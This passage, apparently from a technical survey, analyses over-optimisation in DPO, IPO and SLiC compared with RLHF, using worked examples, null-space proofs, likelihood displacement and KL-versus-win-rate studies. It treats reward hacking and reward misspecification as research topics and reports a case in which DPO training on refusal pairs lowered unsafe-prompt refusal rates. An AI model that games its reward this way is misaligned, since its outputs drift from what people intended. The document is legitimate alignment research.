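| Labels favouring A | DPO gap | IPO gap | B with DPO, β = 1 | B with DPO, β = 10 | B with IPO, β = 1 | B with IPO, β = 10 |
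|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

IPO still errs when it has only a single label, reaching a gap of 1 where 80% agreement would justify 0.6, but the error is now bounded. If the over-fitting account is right, IPO should deteriorate less than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did, though it still over-optimised. One reason may be that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that many policies can have the same ratio, including some far from the reference.

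### Preferred responses that disappear

DPO can over-fit its training data and still give the preferred responses almost no probability, whereas over-fitting normally makes a model reproduce its training examples too faithfully. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. For any β, the DPO loss then reaches its minimum when every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has some probability above zero, however small.

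For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.3 each and spreads the remaining 0.4 over responses not in the data. Labellers prefer A, and β is 1.

| Policy | A | B | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| Rarely gives either | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

The second policy has the lower loss because it makes A, the preferred response, 1,000 times as likely as B, compared with 90 times for the first policy. But the second policy produces A only 1% of the time.

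Fisch and colleagues also study a simple language model that chooses each word independently of the others. Suppose its only words are "soup", "is", "good" and "bad", all initially equally likely, and labellers prefer "soup is good" to "soup is bad". The two sentences differ in one word, so DPO raises the weight of "good" and lowers that of "bad". The probability of "soup is good" starts at 1.6%, rises to about 2.2% and then falls towards zero, while "good good good" becomes almost certain. Real language models take word order into account, so this example only illustrates how training can favour the words that distinguish the preferred response over the response itself.

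Fisch and colleagues call the problem "a classic instance of overfitting". They think their assumptions are fairly realistic, since datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. Their theorem shows that some of the policies that minimise the loss are bad, but training may not reach any of those. A fall in the probability of preferred responses is not always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as this probability fell, and declined only later.

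### Why good results on held-out pairs are not enough

The usual test for over-fitting is to hold back some of the data and check whether the model does worse on those pairs than on the ones it trained on. Two results from Rafailov and colleagues are hard to explain as over-fitting. In the runs with larger KL budgets, quality peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data, when the model had had little chance to memorise pairs by repetition. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs also had no discernible relationship to the quality of the policy's responses. They write that "more seems to be at play than simple supervised learning".

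Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish over-optimisation from over-fitting by calling over-optimisation "a causal or counterfactual phenomenon". The dataset contains labels for responses the reference policy wrote. Training produces a different policy, which may favour other responses, and the data do not show how people would have judged those.

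Their example has four possible responses. With 100 comparisons in the dataset, the reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, a poor one 49% of the time, and two rare ones, X and Y, 0.5% of the time each. The safe response is worth 0.5 and the poor one 0. Either X is worth 1 and Y 0, or the other way round. There is a 13% chance that neither X nor Y appears in the 100 comparisons, in which case both possibilities fit the data equally well. Holding back another ten pairs would probably not help, because there is an 82% chance that they too would contain neither.

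Suppose X is the good response, but training settles on the reward that favours Y. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.26. DPO's optimal policy reaches 0.42 at β = 0.2, but falls to 0.20 at β = 0.1 and almost to zero at β = 0.05, where it gives Y more than 99% of the time. The average error in the reward gap is only 0.02 on pairs from the reference policy, but 0.60 when one of the two responses comes from the policy trained at β = 0.1. The reward is accurate on the kind of data a held-out test would use, but badly wrong about the responses the trained policy prefers.

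This example refutes the strong version of the over-fitting view, in which good performance on new pairs would show that the policy is sound. It doesn't show that over-fitting is harmless or rare. The example works only if training settles on the wrong one of two equally good explanations. It also limits rewards to between 0 and 1, so unanimous labels cannot drive them to infinity as they do in Azar and colleagues' account. Both problems can affect the same model. Huang and colleagues also cite the success of online methods, which collect new labels during training, but this is weaker evidence for their explanation because new labels would also reduce ordinary over-fitting.

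The DPO policy generates the responses on which its implicit reward may be wrong, and at the optimum it generates a response more often because the implicit reward overrates it. In this respect DPO resembles RLHF, even without a search during training. Someone who holds the over-fitting view could reply that supervised models often fail on unfamiliar data and nobody calls that hacking, but a supervised model such as a spam filter does not affect which emails it receives.

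### Whether "hacking" is the right word even for RLHF

The word "hacking" suggests that the policy has cheated. In RLHF, however, training rewards high scores and the policy learns to get them. If people dislike the result, the fault lies in the reward, which has its maximum in the wrong place. "Misspecification" would be a more accurate name, in the broad sense of giving an optimiser the wrong objective. (Gopalan and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a policy that has too few weights to express the true reward.)

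Over-fitting and hacking also overlap, because people use the term "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. A game-playing agent may find one peculiar sequence of moves that happens to score highly, which is much like over-fitting to the reward function. Another may learn a general strategy that maximises the reward but that its designers never wanted.

If the problem is misspecification, it matters less that DPO does no search, since both methods can end with a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. But "misspecification" covers several problems that need different fixes. Collecting more labels for the same pairs would correct an apparent 100% preference that is really 80%, but learning the value of X and Y requires labels for those responses. Neither kind of label would help a policy that cannot express the true reward.

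## The view that the loss leaves unseen responses uncontrolled

On the third view, over-optimisation in DPO is real but has its own cause. The loss only compares pairs of responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of unlabelled responses. Rafailov and colleagues proposed this explanation for the deterioration they measured in 2024. Unlike RLHF, DPO training never scores unfamiliar responses. But they argue that its fitting problem is "heavily under-constrained", so many solutions fit the data, and whichever one training reaches is already the policy.

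### Comparisons as rows of a matrix

The argument treats the policy as a very long list, with one entry for each combination of prompt and response. The entry is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the implicit reward divided by β. A comparison is a list of the same length, q, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the other response and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the difference between two log-ratios, so the general loss becomes

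L = Σ g(β q_i · (log π − log π_ref))

Stacking the comparisons produces a matrix Q, with one row per comparison and one column per combination of prompt and response. Rafailov and colleagues trained on 92,000 comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single prompt has about 10^141 possible responses of 30 tokens. A matrix with so many more columns than rows has a large null space, which is the set of changes to the policy's list that leave every compared difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

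Their Proposition 1 adapts a result that Hejna and colleagues had proved in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences in tasks such as robot control. It has two conditions:

- Some change in the null space affects responses that are in the dataset.
- Every prompt has at least one possible response that is not in the dataset.

Infinitely many policies then reach the minimum of the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. The proof starts with any policy at the minimum and applies a null-space change, u, that lowers the probability of some labelled response. The loss stays the same, but the probabilities may no longer sum to 1. A second change, v, restores the sum to 1 by adjusting the probability of an unseen response. This doesn't affect the loss, because the unseen response appears in no comparison.

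Their example has one prompt and three responses. One label ranks y1 above y2, another ranks y2 above y1, and nobody has compared y3 with anything. The rows of Q are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and the loss is lowest when y1 and y2 have equal log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 | DPO loss per comparison | KL divergence (nats) |
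|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Labelled responses only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Mostly y3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Almost always y3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.69 | 1.59 |

Going from the first row to the third, u subtracts log 4 from the entries for y1 and y2, and v adds log 4 to the entry for y3. Changes of the same kind give any policy of the form (ε, ε, 1 − 2ε), however small ε is. Rafailov and colleagues also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimum, but it is only the limit of these policies, because at zero probability both log-ratios are minus infinity and their difference is undefined. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves, for Bradley–Terry preferences, that a policy at the minimum gives nonzero probability to every labelled response that the reference policy could give.

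The first condition always holds, because lowering the log-ratios of all the labelled responses to a prompt by the same amount never changes the difference between any two of them. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as the harder condition to meet and use the conflicting labels to meet it. But the conflict instead gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite gap between the log-ratios, where a unanimous label would push the gap to infinity. The null space exists in either case, and IPO and SLiC have it too.

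More labels for y1 and y2 would still leave the probability of y3 unconstrained by the loss, like the rare responses in Huang and colleagues' example. Comparisons that include y3 would constrain it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO has a single optimum when every response has some chance of appearing in the comparisons.

### What RLHF does with the same freedom

An explicit reward model has the same null space, since its loss also contains only differences between labelled responses, so the labels in the example don't determine its score for y3. RLHF differs in the second stage, where the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. At β = 1, the policy that mostly gives y3 has a KL penalty of 0.83, and it is optimal only if the reward model happens to score y3 2.77 higher than the other two. In DPO, moving to that policy doesn't change the loss.

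Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, state this difference as a theorem. They argue that every policy PPO can reach by optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. In their example, the reference policy gives y1 and y2 probability 0.5 each and never gives y3, and the only preference label ranks y1 above y2. The DPO loss is minimised whenever y2 has zero probability and y1 does not, so probabilities of (0.1, 0, 0.9) for y1, y2 and y3 are a solution. PPO cannot produce this solution, because any probability on y3 would make the KL penalty infinite.

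The second half of the theorem depends on that zero, but a language model gives every response some probability, however small. Since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, an unrestricted reward model could then lead PPO to any policy that minimises the DPO loss, so the two methods have the same solutions.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also object that the example needs unanimous preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model produces only if rewards are unbounded, and that it lets the learnt reward be wrong by any amount. They construct their own example without these assumptions and prove that a DPO policy can still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy when the data cover too few responses. Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO would ever output the reward function in that example.

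In practice, the methods therefore differ in which solution they tend to pick. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible responses to each, and small neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. Both the DPO policy and the reward model overrated some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of some of these from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. Xu and colleagues credit PPO's result to its KL penalty. This is one small synthetic case, but it isolates the mechanism better than a comparison of large models would.

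### The part of the loss that needs no labels

A closer look at the DPO loss shows where a penalty on unseen responses could have been. For a pair with gap u,

−log σ(u) = −u/2 + log(exp(u/2) + exp(−u/2))

The first term falls as the gap grows in the direction of the label. The second is smallest at u = 0 and rises with the gap in either direction, so it pulls the policy back toward the reference. Its value doesn't depend on which response won, so a trainer could compute it for any two responses, including ones nobody has judged.

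Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive this decomposition for the whole loss and attribute the freedom to the second term. Standard DPO computes this term only for the labelled pairs, where it, like the first term, depends only on differences. They prove that if training computed it over all possible responses, any optimal policy would multiply the reference probability of every unseen response by the same constant. The multiple would be larger for responses that tended to win and smaller for those that tended to lose, so no unseen response could gain probability relative to a preferred one. The sum over all responses is too large to compute, and for some settings no optimum exists, so their practical method uses an approximation.

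Guo and colleagues describe the result of the omission as a reward-hacking effect without a reward model. Like Proposition 1, their theorem assumes a policy that can set each probability separately, so it has the same weakness when applied to a neural network.

### Training in a table and in a network

Bad minima exist, but training does not necessarily reach them. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of the score. A DPO update then raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. Starting from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) with a single label for y1 over y2, the policy is at about (0.92, 0.02, 0.06) when the gap reaches 4 at β = 1, so the unseen response has become less likely. With the two conflicting labels, the updates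 cancel out and the policy stays at the reference.

The null space therefore cannot explain the deterioration by itself, because something has to move the policy into it. The obvious candidate is weight sharing. A language model computes all its probabilities with the same weights, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of responses that nobody compared.

Rafailov and colleagues' toy experiment, the Tree MDP, has this feature. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of step-by-step choice.) The policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options, so there are 27 possible sequences. This is like a language model with a three-word vocabulary writing three-word responses. The policy was a recurrent neural network, which applies the same weights at each step of a sequence. The researchers first trained it to imitate three demonstrations, then applied DPO, IPO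 or SLiC to a single preference between two of the demonstrated sequences, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

All three methods moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the preference data, and the pattern was similar at each β. This probability was concentrated on a few of the unseen sequences. The two sequences in the pair, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability. One DPO run at β = 0.1 appeared to keep much of the probability on the preferred sequence, and three repetitions of the experiment gave varying results. Rafailov and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions.

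Here, unlike in the table, training moved probability to unseen responses, which is consistent with weight sharing as the cause. But the data was deliberately limited to a single preference, which is an extreme shortage. The toy example also has no true reward for the unseen sequences, so it can show that probability moves away from the responses in the data, but not that quality gets worse.

### When a fall in the preferred response is harmless

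In language models, the visible symptom is that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. Part of this fall is expected, because developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble samples from the reference policy. For such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref‖π), the negative of the forward KL divergence, whereas the usual penalty is the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). The average is zero at the start of training and negative after any change to the policy, good or bad.

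Rafailov and colleagues estimated the forward KL divergence on held-out data and found that win rates first improve and then decline as the probability of preferred responses falls. They conclude that some fall in this probability is necessary for improvement but that too much is harmful.

Song and colleagues explain how the fall can be desirable. If neither response in a pair is the best available, a good policy should make both less likely. For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and are equally likely at first, but labellers compare only the first two. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ × reward). At β = 1, the policy fits the labels exactly when θ = 1, and the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both labelled responses have lost probability to the third, which is better but is not in the data.

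This example has no null space, because a single comparison fixes θ, and θ fixes the probability of the unseen response. The outcome is good only because the policy's one adjustable number tracks quality. If it tracked length instead, and the second response was both longer and better, the policy would shift just as strongly to the longest response, however bad it was. The data don't distinguish the two cases. Song and colleagues prove the benefit under assumptions about how the policy generalises, and show that a policy unable to generalise between responses can raise the probability of bad ones.

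### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall "likelihood displacement" and trace where the lost probability goes in real language models. They simplified the problem to a single prompt, which gave the model a statement to accept or reject, and one pair of one-token answers. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

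| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah; variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of Sure |

The third row shows the largest fall in probability, but the fall is harmless because the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. The other rows are more worrying, since training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it output "Yes".

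A language model represents the text so far as one vector and each token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO update moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. Suppose the preferred token's vector is (2, 1) and the rejected token's is (3, −1), where the first coordinate measures how negative a word is and the second how common it is. If the token vectors stay fixed, the update moves the text vector in the direction (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2).

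| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, −1) | −5 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

"No" has become much more likely relative to "Never", so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both. This result followed from the geometry that the model had learnt earlier. It was not due to chance, and the loss did not determine it.

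For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They add up the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs chosen by score. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

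Razin and colleagues also found a case with practical consequences. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the fall. They accept that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a record of improving models.

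Later studies disagree about which responses gain probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) measured a steady decline in the combined probability of the two responses in a pair and inferred that out-of-distribution responses had gained. That inference is loose, because the probability could also have gone to equally good paraphrases of the preferred response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked more responses and found that unseen ones lost probability too. Most of the lost probability went to the sequence that was already most likely under the model. The thesis calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to pushing down responses that are already improbable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue data.

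The squeezing effect fits the idea that DPO doesn't control where the lost probability goes, but not the idea that this probability moves to strange responses. It goes to the model's most likely sequence, which may be sensible or repetitive, depending on the model's earlier training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that DPO is highly sensitive to its starting model, because biases from supervised fine-tuning carry over into the preference stage.

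### Unseen tokens and the log-sum term

Rafailov and colleagues give a second account of the problem at the level of single tokens. It borrows from Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a Q-value estimates the total reward from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. In a model trained with DPO, β times the score of a possible next token can be read as its Q-value. The value of a partial response is then

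V = β log Σ π_ref(token) exp(q(token)/β)

where q is the reward for adding the token plus the value of the longer partial response that results. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that no training response uses at that point. Mistaken values for those tokens feed into the value of the partial response, and from there into the values of earlier tokens. Researchers who train reinforcement learning systems on fixed datasets know this problem as out-of-distribution bootstrapping.

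A small β makes the problem worse. Suppose one token appears in the data, with a reference probability of 0.99 and a q of 1, and another never appears, with a reference probability of 0.01 and a mistaken q of 3. V is 1.02 at β = 10 and 1.06 at β = 1, both close to the first token's q. At β = 0.1 it is 2.54, because V approaches the largest q of any token as β shrinks.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a policy whose implicit reward ranks labelled pairs accurately may still write poor responses. They derive the account from the algebra and do not test it separately. The log-sum makes the token probabilities sum to 1, and it also appears in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It has a special role in DPO because the loss compares two responses. At the first token where the responses differ, the term is the same for both and cancels out of the gap between their implicit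 rewards. At later tokens the preceding text differs, so the terms no longer cancel, and training can widen the gap by making unseen continuations of the rejected response more likely.

### How much freedom a network keeps

Whether Proposition 1 matters for a language model depends on how much the model's shared weights restrict the solutions. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) offers indirect evidence from an experiment on a dialogue dataset. The winner of each training pair was chosen at random, so there was nothing to learn. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO drove the training loss close to zero at every β tested, while its loss on held-out pairs rose. An explicit reward model's loss stayed near that of random guessing. The paper attributes this difference to the implicit reward drawing on far more parameters and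 outputs than a reward model, which has a much smaller final stage.

A policy that can memorise random labels can probably also fit real labels in many ways, with different effects on unseen responses. The test doesn't measure those effects. Large networks can also often memorise random labels if they train for long enough, so the explicit model's failure to do so may partly reflect the training settings.

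This result is compatible with the argument of Gopalan and colleagues that a policy has too few weights to express the true reward, because the two claims concern different sets of responses. A billion weights are plenty for fitting tens of thousands of labelled pairs but far too few for setting the reward of every possible response independently. Many settings of the weights can therefore fit the labels, even if none of them gives the right reward for every response.

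*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes a counterpart of the null space for policies with shared weights. If the candidate responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, comparing them leaves some directions in weight space undetermined, no matter how many labels developers collect. The paper's guarantees for DPO require enough comparisons between responses that the model can tell apart. Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals fail that requirement, and the effect is more damaging because training on them changed the policy in a direction that no labeller had chosen.

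## How quality changes as the KL budget grows

Over-optimisation, whatever its cause, should show up as a hump in a plot of quality against KL divergence. In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly with different values of β and found this hump with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

### The sweep over β

Rafailov and colleagues used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models built for research. They first fine-tuned each model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries, then trained it with each of the three methods on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried seven values of β for each model and method, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run lasted one epoch, or a single pass through the data, and they also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints.

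Quality was measured by win rate. Each policy summarised 256 posts held back from training, and GPT-4 Turbo chose between the policy's summary and the one in the dataset. The order of the two was randomised because the judge is known to be biased by position. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two checkpoints could be due to chance. A rise and then a fall in win rate is less likely to be due to chance if it recurs across methods.

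In runs with a small β, which allows a large KL budget, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies were at their best after a quarter of the epoch. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. The smaller models also tended to get worse after the first quarter. A quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these policies peaked soon after warm-up ended. The checkpoints are too far apart to locate the peak more exactly.

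Smaller models did worse. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger ones, reached lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation. This fits more easily with Gopalan and colleagues' argument that DPO suffers when the policy has too few weights to express the true reward than with a simple over-fitting account. Over-fitting would predict that larger models do worse because they can memorise more, although large networks often generalise better than that reasoning suggests.

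It also differs from what Gao and colleagues found in RLHF, where larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but a larger proxy reward model moved the peak to a higher one. In direct alignment, the policy and the proxy are the same network, so enlarging one enlarges the other. If the implicit reward is a proxy like any other, a larger policy could help for the same reason that a larger reward model helped in RLHF. But a larger policy also starts out producing better text, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

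IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model its quality declined little or not at all. It also ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, so part of its advantage may be that it did not reach the divergences at which the other methods got worse.

Azar and colleagues attributed DPO's over-fitting to its loss, which rewards ever larger gaps when the labels are unanimous. The SLiC loss is flat beyond a gap of 1, yet SLiC performed much like DPO, so over-optimisation can't require a loss that rewards unbounded gaps. Unlike SLiC, IPO pulls larger gaps back towards 1, including those that arise as a side effect of updates on other pairs. This may be why its policies stayed closer to the reference.

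Rafailov and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller scale with Gemma2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, and Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested only DPO and SLiC, and again found a trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, with signs of over-optimisation. This makes it unlikely that the hump is specific to Pythia or to summaries, though it adds only one more pairing of model and dataset.

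### What the fitted curve can show

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the law that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref). They used the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well. The good fit therefore doesn't show that the same process is at work in direct alignment and reinforcement learning.

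The shapes of the curves explain both results. Each formula has two constants, which determine the position and height of its peak. The table compares the three curves when they all start at zero and peak at the same point with a gain of 1.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gao and colleagues' law | Quadratic in √KL | Quadratic in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
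| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0 | −8 |

The quadratic in KL is symmetrical, so it has lost the whole gain at twice the peak's KL divergence. The other two curves rise quickly and fall slowly. They differ by less than a tenth of the peak gain from a quarter of the peak's KL divergence to twice the peak's. If the peak gain were 20 percentage points, the difference would be under 2 points, less than the standard error of a single win rate in this experiment. The two curves separate clearly only far beyond the peak, and even there different constants could bring them closer together.

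The quadratic in √KL also has the same form as Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n sampling, so the data fit that law about as well as the law for reinforcement learning, even though best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues also drew curves of the first type through win rates plotted against the forward KL divergence, a different measure of distance. A formula that fits so many cases is a convenient summary of a steep rise and a slow fall, but its fit is not evidence that the cases share a mechanism.

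Unlike a gold reward score, a win rate must lie between 0 and 100%. The formula eventually falls without limit, so it can hold for win rates only over a restricted range. A stronger test of the formula would be to fit its constants on some runs and predict others, as Gao and colleagues did with their best-of-n law.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

As KL divergence grows, quality rises and then falls in both RLHF and DPO, but it may fall at different rates. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training at matched KL divergences in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed set of response pairs, as in ordinary DPO. In online training, the policy generates two new responses to each prompt, a separate model labels the better one, and the policy learns from that pair.

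Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both offline and online training, so the main difference was where the responses came from. Their design follows Gao and colleagues. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model relabelled the pairs in four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and conversations from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, Tang and colleagues first trained a proxy preference model on the same pairs, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. The policy and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

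The gold model also measured quality, by comparing each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy that had been trained online with the gold model as the judge. With this many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, a third of the standard error in the study by Rafailov and colleagues.

On all four datasets, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, in both online and offline training. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peaks were higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues do not claim that win rate falls more steeply after the peak in offline training.

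The tuning should have helped the offline methods. Their results come from a range of learning rates, values of β and training lengths, whereas the online policies used one fixed configuration, although earlier work had tuned that configuration extensively on summaries.

The advantage of online training is more surprising here than in many reinforcement learning problems, where the learner collects new, accurate rewards as it trains. Here the learner receives no new information from the gold model. The proxy was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so its scores for new responses can only extrapolate from those pairs. If the two methods reached the same end point, as RLHF and DPO should under ideal conditions, online sampling would bring no benefit.

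The use of IPO complicates this inference. IPO scores a response by how often it beats responses from the policy that generated the data. Offline, those responses are fixed, but online they come from the current policy, so the target changes during training. The two versions of IPO can therefore have different optimal policies, which may explain some of the gap even if offline training reaches its target. DPO doesn't have this complication when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every response. Tang and colleagues expect similar results for DPO because the algorithms have behaved similarly in other experiments.

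### Explanations that Tang and colleagues tested

One possible explanation is coverage. During online training the policy writes many responses that are not in the original data, and it may learn more from this variety. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000 with the standard settings, and the proxy's labels. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on the same data.

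On three datasets, shuffling removed most of the advantage, and the policy did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs. On Chat Arena it came much closer to the online result, so coverage may have mattered more there. Performance held steady when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, and worsened as they shuffled it more.

The order matters because each online batch contains responses that the policy is likely to give at that point in training. If an update makes a poor response more common, the response will probably appear in one of the next batches, where the proxy can give it a low score. In shuffled data, the same correction may come long before or long after the policy develops the fault. This is one plausible reading of the result, and it fits the view that DPO's loss does not control unseen responses.

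Song and colleagues attribute the advantage of online methods to coverage, arguing that offline training suffers most when the preference data are not diverse enough. The shuffling test doesn't refute this explanation, because a policy trained on the shuffled pairs develops differently from the online policy and may come to favour responses that the online policy never produced, which the saved data don't cover. The test does show that a policy can be trained on everything a successful policy learnt from and still not become similar to it.

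Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor data explained the offline policy's low win rate. They used the final online policies, which had high win rates, to write new pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled these pairs. This gave the offline policy better responses and more accurate labels than the online policy had learnt from. It improved only slightly on the fine-tuned starting model, and its win rate remained low.

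Tang and colleagues think this conflicts with theory, which they take to predict a policy better than the one that generated the data. They suspect the theory fails because it assumes that the data cover every possible response. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because the optimal policy in the derivation of DPO and IPO is a reweighted version of the reference policy. If the reference is a weak model and the data come from a strong one, the optimal policy may still be much weaker than the strong model.

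Data from a policy close to the starting model did help. Such pairs resemble those that online training would produce in its first stage. Good responses from a distant policy were less useful than ordinary ones that the policy being trained might have written.

Tang and colleagues also asked whether offline policies do worse than online ones because they are less accurate at identifying the better of two responses. The proxy preference model was more accurate than a policy of the same size, but more accurate offline policies did not tend to write better responses. The gap between online and offline policies also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not compare two responses.

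They found that the preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely during both online and offline training, most clearly in offline training. Razin and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement. The online policies still improved more, which is further evidence that a policy's responses can get better even as the preferred responses become less likely.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, a later theoretical paper, suggests that neither RLHF nor DPO is always better. It divides the performance gap between them into a part that remains with perfect optimisation and a part due to limited data. The first part depends on what the policy and the reward model can each express, and RLHF, DPO or online DPO can perform best depending on which model is misspecified. The second part can favour RLHF. In a constructed example with a sparse true reward, a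 separate reward model needs far fewer samples than DPO to learn something useful.

### Best and final checkpoints

Ono and colleagues compared DPO with a reinforcement learning method, Dr. GRPO, on Reddit summaries, using policies with 1 billion parameters. They report each method's peak quality, which developers can achieve if they stop training at the right moment, and its quality at the final checkpoint, which shows how much is lost by training past the peak.

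| Policy | Win rate before preference training | Best win rate | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.7% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 15.7% | 55.8% | 21.0% |

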